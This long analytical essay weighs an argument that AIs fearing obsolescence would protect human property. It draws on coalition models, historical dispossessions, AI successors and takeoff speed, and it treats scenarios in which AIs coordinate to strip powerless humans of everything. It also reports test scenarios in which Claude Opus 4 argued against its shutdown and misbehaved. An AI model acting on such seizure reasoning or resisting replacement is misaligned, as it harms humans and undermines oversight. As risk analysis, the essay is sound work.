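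A rule that excludes humans isn't universal, but that might not trouble AIs. Collective enforcement needs the support of its enforcers, so AIs could treat every AI equally and leave out humans, who would enforce nothing. "Only AIs can own property" is also a very clear rule. Universal rules may well produce better societies, but property can clearly survive without them. According to Wallis and North (2013), only a fairly small number of societies have learned to make and enforce rules that treat everyone the same on a wide scale, and only within the last three centuries.

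### If nothing counted except power

Grace feared that looters might turn on each other after the first raid. In "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when that would happen in a society where nobody can make a binding promise. In the simplest version, a group that holds more than half of the total power can remove everybody else. Those removed lose everything, including any say in what happens next. The survivors share the society's wealth in proportion to their power, so each wants to belong to the weakest group that can win and then last.

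A group lasts if it is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no smaller group within it could remove the rest and be safe afterwards. A smaller group that could win but would then fall apart is no threat, because the members who would be removed next refuse to join it.

If humans have a power of 2 and two AIs have powers of 4 and 5, the total is 11, so removing anyone takes more than 5.5. The AIs have 9 between them, enough to remove the humans. But the stronger AI would then have 5 of the remaining 9 and could remove the weaker one, which foresees this and refuses. The humans refuse to join either AI against the other for the same reason. Everybody keeps their property, and the humans are safe because the weaker AI needs them to keep the stronger one from having a majority.

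If the humans' power is reduced to 0.5 and there are three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the AIs together have 12 out of 12.5. If they remove the humans, each AI's share grows by about 4%, and none of them has more than half of the remaining 12. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the pair would then remove the weaker, so the weaker would not take part. The three AIs can therefore take everything from humans and live in peace with one another.

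If humans have 0.5 and there are only two AIs, with 4 and 5, the stronger AI holds more than half of the total 9.5. It needs no allies, and it takes everything from both the other AI and the humans.

More power does not always make humans safer. The table shows the results under the same rules when the three AIs stay at 3, 4 and 5 and human power varies, leaving out exact ties.

| Human power | Who survives |
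|---|---|
| Less than 1 | The three AIs |
| Between 1 and 5 | Humans and the two weaker AIs |
| Between 5 and 12 | The three AIs |
| More than 12 | Humans alone |

In the second row, the two weaker AIs could join the strongest AI against the humans, or join the humans against the strongest AI. Either alliance would last, but the weaker AIs get a larger share when their partner is less powerful. Once human power passes 5, they would get a smaller share with the humans than with the strongest AI, so the AIs combine to remove the humans. Humans would do best here with enough power to be useful allies but not enough to dominate the alliance.

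Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when members are almost equal in power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last under majority rule. So if four well-matched AIs robbed humans, three of them would then remove the fourth, whereas seven could stop after robbing humans. An AI deciding whether to join a raid would need to know how many others there were and how strong, and a small mistake could be fatal. AIs' doubts about one another therefore give humans some protection, but better information would weaken it.

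In these examples, humans matter only when their power could change the outcome of a contest between AIs. With a power of 2, they stop one AI from overpowering another. With a power of 0.5, they change nothing, because each contest among the AIs ends the same way with or without them. The present balance of power gives truly powerless humans no protection, because the AIs can rob them safely if the AIs are stable among themselves, and sparing humans will not save the AIs if they are not.

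The same holds for an AI that becomes obsolete. Suppose the AI with a power of 3 falls to 0.4 while the others stay at 4 and 5. The strongest AI now has more than half of all power and takes everything. Whether the fallen AI once voted to spare humans makes no difference, since nobody in this society remembers or rewards anything. The AI with 4 is ruined too, so it had good reason to care about the strength of the AI below it, but no such reason to care about humans.

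An AI that expects to lose power therefore wants a rule that protects owners regardless of their strength, which this model leaves out. It would want such a rule most if it were unsure of its future rank, since an AI certain of staying at the top would gain little from one. Assadi's argument has to rest on this uncertainty, because the current balance of power doesn't support it once humans are weak. Even then, a rule protecting every AI would serve a worried AI as well as a rule protecting every owner, unless the AI doubted that the narrower rule would hold.

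The other way out is for humans to keep some power. *Guarding the Guardians* argues that rulers can credibly promise to protect rights only if they share power more widely than they would like. Sharing power works because it increases the number of people willing to defend the existing order, whoever they are. Humans would count as sharing power if they had a vote or controlled something AIs need, but not if they only held property titles that others had to enforce.

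### Four lines AIs might draw

A sharp line between robbers and their victims is not enough to make robbery safe for the robbers. Grace suggested studying how the law treats people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, and her list includes the dead. The line between the living and the dead is as sharp as any between owners, and the dead can't resist, trade or bear a grudge, yet courts generally carry out their wills. This is partly because living heirs can sue, but surely also because everybody who makes a will expects to die. An AI choosing among possible lines would therefore want to know which side of each it would be on in a hundred years.

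| Who loses their property | How easy the line is to see | Which AIs it would later endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Very easy, apart from ems and mixtures | None directly, but idle AIs if others think idleness was the real reason |
| Owners who are no longer useful | Hard, because usefulness fades by degrees | Every AI that expects to become obsolete |
| Owners without advanced ways to coordinate | Depends on how large the gap is | AIs that missed the latest advance |
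| Owners whose title dates from before AI | Easy, if the old registers survive | AIs that bought from humans, and eventually any AI with an old title |

Usefulness is the line that best supports the argument for human safety, because nearly every AI would reject it. The weakest working AIs on Assadi's ladder would fall below it first, and the others would follow. The line is also vague, since it is unclear whether an AI counts as useful if it still has one client or could find work at half its present wage. Once AIs had accepted that useless owners could lose their property, they would argue about every marginal case, and each successful seizure would make the next slightly easier to justify. They would have no clear boundary to fall back to, like the stream in Friedman's example.

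The strongest AIs would be more tempted to draw the line at the ability to coordinate. Those that could read each other's minds might honour agreements among themselves and rob everyone who couldn't. Assadi replies that this line is hard to use if AIs vary widely in that ability. He uses the example of Amazon and the ice cream seller to argue that even a huge gap need not lead to robbery.

Filan restated the point as a general rule that each party gets the kinds of property and trade it can understand. Humans would then keep their land, shares and bank accounts, which they understand well enough to live on, and AIs would have arrangements among themselves that no human could follow. Assadi agreed, as long as both sides had started in the same system of property.

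Part of the ice cream seller's safety comes from the businesses between him and Amazon in sophistication. They range from a beach café, which is only a little more sophisticated than his cart, to café chains and supermarkets, and many of them buy from Amazon or sell through it. If Amazon took the property of everyone below a certain level of sophistication, many of its customers and suppliers would wonder where that level was. Humans would benefit in the same way from AIs at every level of skill, but would lose most of this protection if all AIs made the same advance within a few years, leaving a wide gap between them and humans.

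A line based on the age of a title could threaten AIs' own property. AIs could declare that property acquired before they were allowed to own anything had no standing, because its owners had gained it under rules that AIs had no part in. But the accounting AIs bought their three warehouses from humans, who had bought them from other humans. If those old titles were void, the sellers had no ownership to pass on to the AIs. AIs could fix this by exempting any buyer that had paid for its property after the cut-off date, which would leave almost nobody but humans and their heirs exposed.

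A later generation can choose a later cut-off date, so any property title could eventually fall before one. Restarting a pension system raises the same problem. An AI that planned to live for centuries on what it had already bought should therefore dislike cut-off dates.

That leaves the line critics of the argument have in mind, between humans and AIs. No AI will ever become human, so an AI that becomes obsolete stays on the same side of it. Assadi asks why a conflict would naturally set AIs against humans, when there could be mixed alliances of both, or rival alliances of AIs once humans had little to offer. He adds that today's AIs don't seem to have a particularly alien culture. This is a fair reply to the claim that AIs are bound to unite against humans, but a weaker one to the claim that rival AIs could agree on taking human property. Countries that compete fiercely have often agreed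 to divide up land that belonged to neither of them.

Seizing humans' property endangers idle AIs only if their successors think the seizure was acceptable because the humans were idle, rather than because they were human. By the calculation in the section on pensions, when humans own 5% of all wealth, an AI loses from the seizure if it adds more than about 7 percentage points to the AI's chance of being robbed once idle. Suppose the seizure would add 50 percentage points if the AI's successors thought idleness was the reason, and nothing otherwise. The AI should then oppose the seizure if it sees more than about a 15% chance that they will think so. If humans own 20%, that threshold rises to about 69%.

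So when humans own little, even a modest doubt about what the line meant would be enough to protect them, provided that most AIs shared the doubt and cared about their distant future. AIs that wanted the farms could try to remove that doubt beforehand by passing a law guaranteeing the property of idle AIs and waiting for a few generations of them to retire in comfort. An AI that saw the couple lose their farm could then have good evidence that nothing similar would happen to its warehouses. Humans would be much harder to single out if the first idle AIs had to rely on the same law and courts as idle humans.

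## What happened to other owners when one group was dispossessed

Governments and conquerors have often taken property from one group of owners and spared the others. For the argument about obsolescence, it matters whether the other owners became less secure afterwards and whether they foresaw this, because a danger deters only people who foresee it.

### Where the takings spread

Assadi's main example of ruin is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The state nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income for these years, and their estimates largely support his figure for industry. The table shows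 output on the territory that became the Soviet Union, with 1913 as 100.

| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 73 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 49 | 53 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 49 | 45 |

The First World War accounts for most of the fall up to 1917. Markevich and Harrison blame the later decline more on confiscation than on the civil war. Half of the whole decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, when the state was nationalising large firms. Small workshops, most of which stayed in private hands until late 1920, lost only 6% of their output that year. But large factories also depended more on the railways, which were breaking down, so nationalisation may not explain the whole difference. Civil war can also do enormous damage by itself, as it did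 in the Confederate states, where production fell by half during the American Civil War.

The peasants' experience fits Assadi's argument well. In 1917 they took over the landlords' estates with the Bolsheviks' approval. By the following summer, armed brigades were taking the peasants' own grain. Peasants then had no reason to grow more than they needed, and harvests shrank until the famine of 1921. Recovery began in 1922, after the government had allowed markets again, but at the end of the 1920s Stalin took the peasants' land and forced them into collective farms.

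It is less clear that the first seizure caused the later ones. The Bolsheviks opposed private property in general, and Assadi notes that they even anticipated abolishing money in their 1919 programme. A peasant could have learned what was coming from the party's pamphlets, whatever happened to the landlords. The peasants could also withhold their work, which idle humans could not do.

In 2000, Zimbabwe's government began supporting independence war veterans who were occupying white-owned farms. Within a few years it had taken most of the country's roughly 4,500 large commercial farms. The economist Craig Richardson argued in "The Loss of Property Rights and the Collapse of Zimbabwe" (2005) that the damage spread through the banks. Farmers had borrowed against their land titles, so when the titles became worthless, the banks lost their collateral. The economy shrank by at least 40% between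 1999 and 2008.

Other owners did become less secure. In 2005 the police demolished homes and market stalls in the cities, most of them owned by poor black people, and the United Nations estimated that 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both. The central bank later took foreign currency from private accounts. A 2007 law required foreign-owned companies to transfer a majority stake to black Zimbabweans. Banks and foreign investors had seen danger early and pulled back, but a market trader in Harare had much less reason to treat a white farmer's eviction as a warning.

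Here too, all the seizures may have had one cause. The government had been short of money since the late 1990s, when it made large payments to the veterans and sent troops to Congo, and it faced a strong new opposition party. It might have taken property from people in the cities even if it had left the farms alone.

Zimbabwe also shows that output can recover without the old owners. Its tobacco crop fell by about four fifths between 2000 and 2008 but had passed its earlier peak by 2018, and small farmers on the seized land grew much of it.

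Uganda supports the same conclusion as Russia and Zimbabwe, but it is weaker evidence. In August 1972 its military ruler, Idi Amin, gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. He first targeted non-citizens, but officials then rejected many citizens' papers. The government handed out more than 5,000 Asian-owned businesses and farms, many of them to soldiers. In December it took over British-owned companies and tea estates. Sugar production, which had reached about 150,000 tonnes in 1968, had almost stopped by the early 1980s.

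The line between owners who kept their property and owners who lost it had therefore moved twice in four months. But Ugandan owners had been insecure before the expulsion. The previous government had announced in 1970 that it would take a 60% share of the largest companies, and Amin's soldiers had begun killing his opponents in 1971. Later governments invited the Asians back and returned much of their property because the country needed their money and skills. Idle humans could not expect AIs to return their property for that reason.

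### Where the line held

The critic who answered Roko Mijic on LessWrong cited American slavery as an example of a lasting line between people who had property rights and people who did not. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that black people could not be American citizens. It also ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law. Judges can evidently protect some people's property strictly while excluding millions of others from owning any.

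No one came to enslave white Southerners, although the reasons given for slavery could have applied to them too. Abraham Lincoln made this point in a private note, probably written in 1854. If a man may enslave another for having darker skin, he reasoned, then he must himself be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin, and if the excuse is superior intellect, to the first man who is cleverer than he is. This was a good argument against slavery but a poor forecast, because slaveholders gave general reasons while following a rule that was simply about black people. Virginia had also ruled in 1662 that children took their mother's status, so a white planter knew that his wife's children would be free.

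Free black people, who numbered nearly half a million by 1860, were in far more danger of enslavement than white people. Kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free black residents to leave or be enslaved. White slaveholders mainly feared the people they had enslaved. Assadi notes that slave revolts have ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. AIs would have no such reason to fear humans who were too weak to rebel.

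Emancipation was another case in which the loss of one kind of property didn't spread to others. By 1865 slaveholders had lost what the law had treated as about $3 billion of property, nearly all of it without compensation. Owners of factories and railways had no reason to think they were next. Even the planters kept most of their land, and President Andrew Johnson gave them back much of the land the army had set aside for freed people.

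In 1942 the US army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, two thirds of them American citizens. Many had only days to sell their farms, shops and cars, and took whatever neighbours offered. In 1983 a federal commission estimated that they had lost income and property worth between $810 million and $2 billion in that year's dollars. The army did not remove German or Italian Americans as a group, and there is little sign that other Californian landowners felt less safe. Some of these landowners had lobbied for the removal, and an official of a growers' association in Salinas told the *Saturday Evening Post* that its members had selfish reasons for wanting Japanese farmers gone.

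When the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about like a loaded weapon for any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need. No later government has used it to remove a whole ethnic group, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000.

People of Japanese descent in Hawaii fared much better. The army detained fewer than 2,000 of them, even though Japan had attacked Hawaii. They made up more than a third of the islands' population, and their work protected them because the economy could not have run without it. Humans who did no work would not have this protection.

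### Nazi Germany and Niemöller's warning

At the start of 1933, Jews owned about 100,000 businesses in Germany. By the spring of 1938 they owned about 40,000, and after the pogrom that November the state excluded them from business altogether. Most other owners kept their private firms. Buchheim and Scherner's *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) found that industrial firms still had ample scope to decide what to make and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war projects, the state generally offered firms a choice of contracts and didn't force them to sign. One reason was that officials believed private property made firms more efficient.

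Nazi ideology made it easier to confine dispossession to Jewish owners. Unpopular Front's *How Socialist were the National Socialists?* argues that Nazism never fundamentally threatened private property and that the Nazis regarded German capitalists as an expression of Aryan superiority. A non-Jewish steel magnate could therefore believe that the party hated Jewish owners because they were Jewish, and that it admired him as a capitalist.

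Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, thinks owners were much less secure than this account suggests. The state forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933. In 1937 it virtually confiscated the Salzgitter iron ore fields, after Hermann Göring threatened to use economic sabotage laws against executives who resisted. Hayes also quotes a memorandum of an October 1938 meeting of leading industrialists. Its author, probably the head of Germany's largest steel company, thought that expropriation would be unavoidable if the state found the industrialists' performance unsatisfactory, and that business had never been in such danger.

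Non-Jewish owners were afraid, but the robbery of Jews does not seem to have been the cause. The government had forced the Junkers sale before most Jewish owners had lost their firms. The industrialists in 1938 were worried about a demand for another billion marks of exports. To frighten companies, officials cited the seized ore fields and other measures against uncooperative firms as precedents they could repeat. Owners thought they would be safe if they produced what the state wanted.

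The large banks' fear of state ownership made the robbery of Jews worse. In 1937 and 1938, they worried that the government would set up a state company to take over Jewish businesses. Its success would strengthen the case for state ownership, and its failure might ruin firms that had been the banks' customers. According to Hayes, this worry made the banks keener to finance the takeovers themselves. Assadi expects AIs that fear for their property to defend humans. But these bankers tried to protect private business by helping to rob one group of owners, and AIs might do the same if they thought a seizure was coming anyway.

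Nazi Germany's seizures of property spread from Jews to other owners. After conquering Poland in 1939, Germany set up an agency to seize Polish as well as Jewish property in the lands it annexed. In Germany itself, the Gestapo took over many monasteries in 1940 and 1941. A Protestant factory owner in Stuttgart could still feel fairly safe.

Assadi borrows his warning from Martin Niemöller's words about the Nazis, who came for one group after another while he said nothing, until nobody was left to speak for him. Niemöller varied the list of groups in his speeches after the war, often beginning with the Communists. His words describe quite well how the regime destroyed its opponents, including political parties, trade unions and troublesome churchmen. They also express guilt, because he thought he should have spoken up whether or not he was in danger.

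Niemöller's words work much less well as a forecast for property owners. The Gestapo arrested him in 1937 because he was a prominent critic of the regime's church policy, and most pastors who stayed quiet kept their parishes. Most non-Jewish factory owners who said nothing about the dispossession of their Jewish competitors kept their factories, at least until the war reached them.

Germans reacted differently when the state targeted people it considered unproductive. Between January 1940 and August 1941, government doctors gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and asylums, many of whom they judged unable to work. On 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He said that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. Three weeks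 later, Hitler ordered an end to the gassings, but doctors kept killing patients less openly. Historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced Hitler's order.

Galen's protest concerned lives rather than property, and many Germans had relatives among the patients, so affection may have mattered as much as fear. His argument is still the closest precedent for the claim about obsolescence, because his listeners all expected to grow old and could fear becoming targets themselves. They did not expect to become Jews, and he preached no comparable sermon about the Jews.

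### Conquest and Assadi's two explanations

Assadi thinks people who worry about AI exaggerate when they say, as they often do, that technologically advanced societies have killed less advanced ones and taken their land. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands, and that the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule. Filan replied that ancient conquerors such as the Romans often enslaved people who resisted them. Assadi answered that even in Gaul the Romans did not enslave everyone or take most of the land.

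Conquerors have rarely taken everything, but their reasons for holding back would do little to protect idle humans. The Spanish kept local nobles because people already obeyed them, which made Mexico easier to govern. Assadi tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. A conqueror usually gains by letting farmers farm, but Yelü Chucai could not have made that argument if the Chinese had produced nothing.

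The Indian princes offer better support for Assadi. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company annexed several states, including Jhansi and Nagpur, whose rulers had died without a natural heir. It also annexed Awadh, saying that its king governed badly, and took villages from many landlords there. In 1857 many of the dispossessed joined a large rebellion. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes, and Britain mostly did so for nearly ninety years. In this case the seizures spread, other owners saw the danger, and Britain largely stopped. But these owners could raise soldiers, and Britain needed their help to rule India.

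The princes did worse once nobody needed them. Indian troops took Hyderabad in 1948. Independent India's constitution guaranteed the former rulers annual payments in return for giving up their states, but parliament abolished the payments in 1971. Other owners also lost around the same time, when the government nationalised the largest banks and weakened the constitutional protection of property.

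Assadi thinks removing the Cherokees was a mistake that hurt the United States itself. Thomas Jefferson had wanted tribes to take up modern farming and give up the rest of their land in a partly forced sale. Assadi says they might have needed only a tenth of their land to farm this way. The Cherokees did much of what Jefferson wanted, but settlers moved in anyway, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the deal. Assadi argues that this gave tribes farther west good reason to distrust American promises, which made the later Indian wars worse.

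The timing fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises a count by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. In the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The army marched most of the Cherokees west in 1838, just before the change.

Anderson and McChesney have a different explanation. *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, describes their theory that settlers and Indians compared what they expected to lose by fighting with what they expected to lose by negotiating, so anything that reduced the losses from fighting led to more of it. Until the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or with a local militia. The war with Mexico then gave the country a standing army that could fight for them. Both explanations may be true, but the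 count can't distinguish between them. Tribes also kept signing treaties with the federal government, including 52 between 1853 and 1856.

Those signatures are poor evidence of trust, because a tribe might sign only to avoid something worse. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion, and Activism* (2020) also models coercion that comes before negotiation and can occur even when the two sides avoid war. Even if distrust made some tribes fight, the United States may have gained overall because fear made others sell cheaply.

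White landowners' property generally remained secure while Indigenous nations were dispossessed. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) criticises the usual history of American growth for praising the government's establishment of private property while saying little about this dispossession. That the two happened together suggests AIs could dispossess humans and still keep their own property secure. Some white owners did lose out, however. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court refused to recognise land purchases that private buyers had made from tribes in the 1770s, because only the government could buy Indian land. AIs that had bought warehouses from humans might worry that a similar ruling would invalidate their purchases.

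Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which one group gained by taking everything from another. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and he says its small population gradually lost many of its tools. British settlers arrived in 1803, fought the Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s, and sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many soon died. Thousands of people today trace their descent from Aboriginal Tasmanians. Assadi says AIs need not treat humans this way, because the gap in capability between the settlers and the Tasmanians was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate, but the colony's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the remaining bands to give themselves up.

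If Assadi's explanations are right, a small gap and a shared legal system should have kept other groups safe.

| Group | Gap in technology | Shared legal system | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | Very large | None | All their land |
| Indian princes under Britain | Moderate | Treaties | Several states, while most survived |
| Cherokees | Moderate, and shrinking | Treaties and access to federal courts | Nearly all their land in the East |
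| Japanese Americans | None | Yes, and most were citizens | Many farms and businesses |
| German Jews | None | Yes, with full citizenship until 1935 | Everything |

The pattern does not support Assadi's view. The Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper and commercial farms, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and distributed the land to white citizens by lottery. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland, whose technology he considers much better than the Tasmanians', also lost most of their land. A smaller technological gap may have helped more of them to survive, but it did not save their property. A shared legal system probably does make a seizure more harmful to those who carry it out, but the rulers of Germany and Georgia were willing to accept that harm.

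Assadi's case is also weaker against partial losses. When Filan asked about them, Assadi granted that Jefferson's plan made economic sense for the United States, though he did not call it just. He could imagine humans who fought a war with AIs ending up like the Cherokees, with less than they were supposed to get. Taking 90% of a people's land by treaty may frighten other owners much less than seizing everything.

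### How much weight the cases can bear

Famous cases are a biased sample. Historians rarely write about a rich minority whose neighbours considered robbing it but left it alone, or about the other US states leaving Alaska's wealth alone, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often strong groups rob weak ones. The cases may also overstate how often robbery spreads to other owners, because people remember the seizures that wrecked a country or ended in mass death, and could easily miss a government that took a few estates and then stopped.

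The takers' motives matter more than the number of cases. Under both the Bolsheviks and the Nazis, the reason for the first seizure was a better guide to who would be next than the seizure itself. The Bolsheviks objected to private ownership, so every owner was in danger. The Nazis were hostile to Jews and later treated Poles similarly, while most German owners kept their firms. Ideology also led governments to ignore their own interests, as when Amin expelled the people who ran much of Uganda's trade. Assadi thinks this makes such cases less relevant to AI, since the usual worry is about AIs that rob humans for practical reasons, but he doesn't rule out that AIs could develop nationalist ideologies.

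Everyone in these cases was human, and most of the victims were still doing useful work, so the takers lost something by dispossessing them that they would not lose by dispossessing idle humans. But most of the owners who stood by could be sure that they would never belong to the group losing its property. White Californians, for example, knew they would not become Japanese. The record therefore contains very little evidence about owners who expect to join the victims one day, as AIs would in the argument about obsolescence, and the closest example is Galen's congregation.

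People who helped the victims often acted from sympathy or conscience. The missionary Samuel Worcester went to prison in Georgia for refusing to accept the state's authority over Cherokee land. Bob Fletcher, a farm inspector in California, quit his job in 1942 to run the farms of three Japanese American families, paid their taxes and mortgages, and gave the farms back when they returned. AIs that cared only about their own property would not help humans out of sympathy or conscience.

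## Would AIs expect to become obsolete, and would they side with humans?

Bishop Galen's listeners could fear for themselves because they all expected to grow old. An AI that sees the couple outside Lyon lose their farm has the same reason for fear only if it expects that it will later still exist, own property, care what happens to that property, and no longer be earning. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has nothing to save for, however capable it is. Assadi told Filan that it would not make sense to give property to AIs like Claude Opus 4.5, which was then among the most capable. He has in mind owners with fairly consistent goals that persist across situations.

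### Upgrades

Unlike people, who can't avoid ageing, an AI might avoid obsolescence by improving itself. If the accounting AI could keep learning the newest methods, it would keep its clients and never become idle, so it would have little reason to care how idle owners were treated. The section on pensions gives a rough calculation for the case where humans own 5% of all wealth. In that case, an AI that puts its chance of becoming idle below about 6% would gain from seizing human property, even if every idle owner were certain to be robbed later.

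Assadi replied by asking why humans couldn't keep upgrading too. Filan thought AIs had an advantage because engineers could design them from the start to accept improvements, whereas the human brain didn't evolve to be upgraded. Assadi brought up ems, which would run on computers just as AIs do. Filan answered that nobody would have designed an em's structure for upgrading either. He called this very speculative, since developers have so far mostly made AIs bigger and more confusing.

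Humans who could upgrade enough to earn a living would not need the argument about obsolescence. It matters for people like the couple, who may not want their minds rebuilt or may be unable to pay for it. Assadi's question is more useful as a reminder that upgrading may be hard for AIs too.

Upgrading may also be expensive. Suppose the accounting AI has to spend $1 million this year to keep up with its rivals, $2 million next year and $4 million the year after. It needs secure savings while it is still working, and it could easily run out of money while its rivals are still improving. But until its money runs out, a rule that protected working AIs and let others rob idle ones would suit it well enough. Upgrades therefore let each AI put off thinking about obsolescence, but they don't remove the fear of it.

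### Successors with the same goals

An AI may not mind losing its job to a newer one that wants the same things. If an AI that wants only paperclips gives its savings to a better AI that wants only paperclips, it loses nothing it cares about. The savings would always belong to a working AI, so the older AI would not need a rule that protects idle owners.

An AI that could leave its wealth to a successor would have much less reason to defend human property, even if it valued the successor's money somewhat less than its own. In the example from the section on pensions, an AI with $100 could expect to lose up to $72 if idle owners were certain to be robbed. If it could hand everything to a successor before it retired, and valued money in the successor's hands 90% as much as money in its own, it would expect to lose at most $7.20. Seizing human property would bring it about $5.30 if humans owned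 5% of all wealth and $11.10 if they owned 10%, so it would have no reason to defend them once they owned more than about 7%.

Assadi's account of how AIs change suggests that good heirs will be hard to make. He told Filan that neither a brain nor an AI stores its values separately from everything else it has learned, so values will drift as new models replace old ones. If each generation kept 90% of what the previous one cared about, only about 35% would remain after ten generations. An AI that cared about the distant future might prefer to keep its property and sit idle, and would then need protection after all. Humans would most need help from the AIs best able to avoid this problem, those skilled enough to build and check their own successors.

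A little evidence suggests that present models care about what replaces them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. In Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 says in an interview before its retirement that it is at peace with retiring but hopes its "spark" will endure in some form.

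An AI would give these answers if it counted a like-minded successor as a partial continuation of itself, but a model might also give them after learning from many human books about death and legacy. Anthropic warns that the setting of such an interview can bias the answers. Neither model had money to leave to anyone, and nobody has tested whether a model would give up savings for a successor.

### If no better AI ever comes

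AIs could also stop fearing obsolescence if progress ended. Filan suggested that designers might one day have found every improvement that each atom of matter allows. Assadi thought that was a long way off. He added that much of the past century's growth came from social inventions, such as better ways of managing large companies, and that these might continue after basic science was finished.

He also argued that demand could keep changing even after AIs stopped improving. When he was twelve, there was a fad for Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bands that children wore on their wrists. Another year the fad might be slap bracelets, and the AIs best at making one might not be best at making the other. An AI could therefore lose its work because fashions changed, even if nobody had built a more capable one.

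This is a weak substitute for progress. An AI close to the limits of what is possible could probably learn to make both kinds of bracelet, and if it couldn't, it could wait for the kind it makes to come back. It would want protection for owners who were between jobs, which would not include humans, since they would not be returning to work. AIs could easily protect the savings of anyone who had worked in the past fifty years and leave the couple with nothing.

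A ceiling on AI progress could do harm long before anyone reached it, because the arrangement, like a pension scheme, can unravel once people foresee its last generation. Assadi's remaining defence is that weaker AIs could threaten to strike, and this threat does not depend on further progress.

### One AI that outgrows the rest

So far, the older AI has had no control over where better AIs came from. An AI that got far ahead of the whole world economy could decide which AIs came next and stop anyone else from building a rival. No later AI could then treat it as it had treated the couple.

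Whether this could happen depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Assadi uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without new chips. The main quantity in the model is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

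Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time their software becomes twice as efficient, they can do twice as much research in a month, but new ideas also become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows what follows if *r* stays constant and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient.

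| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | About 4 months | About 8 days | About 20 months |

In practice, *r* wouldn't stay constant for so long, because the software would approach physical limits. But the table shows why modest disagreements about *r* can lead to very different predictions about the future.

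Assadi calls the existing estimates extremely noisy. Where researchers can measure progress well, as with soybean yields, *r* is usually below 1, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. For software, he most trusts the figures from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers record every change they accept, and those figures give the lowest estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

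Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that *r* for AI has recently been above 1. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion lower, at 5–10%, because recent progress has also relied on more chips and more outside data. During an explosion, there would be no time to build many chips, and AIs would have to produce all their data themselves. He writes that an AI shut in a room can discover new facts about chess but not about geography.

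### What changed in 2026

Much more evidence of AI speeding up AI research has emerged since Assadi last edited that essay in January 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this.

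Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI use, which METR stressed was very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison years. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could show others how to go faster. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

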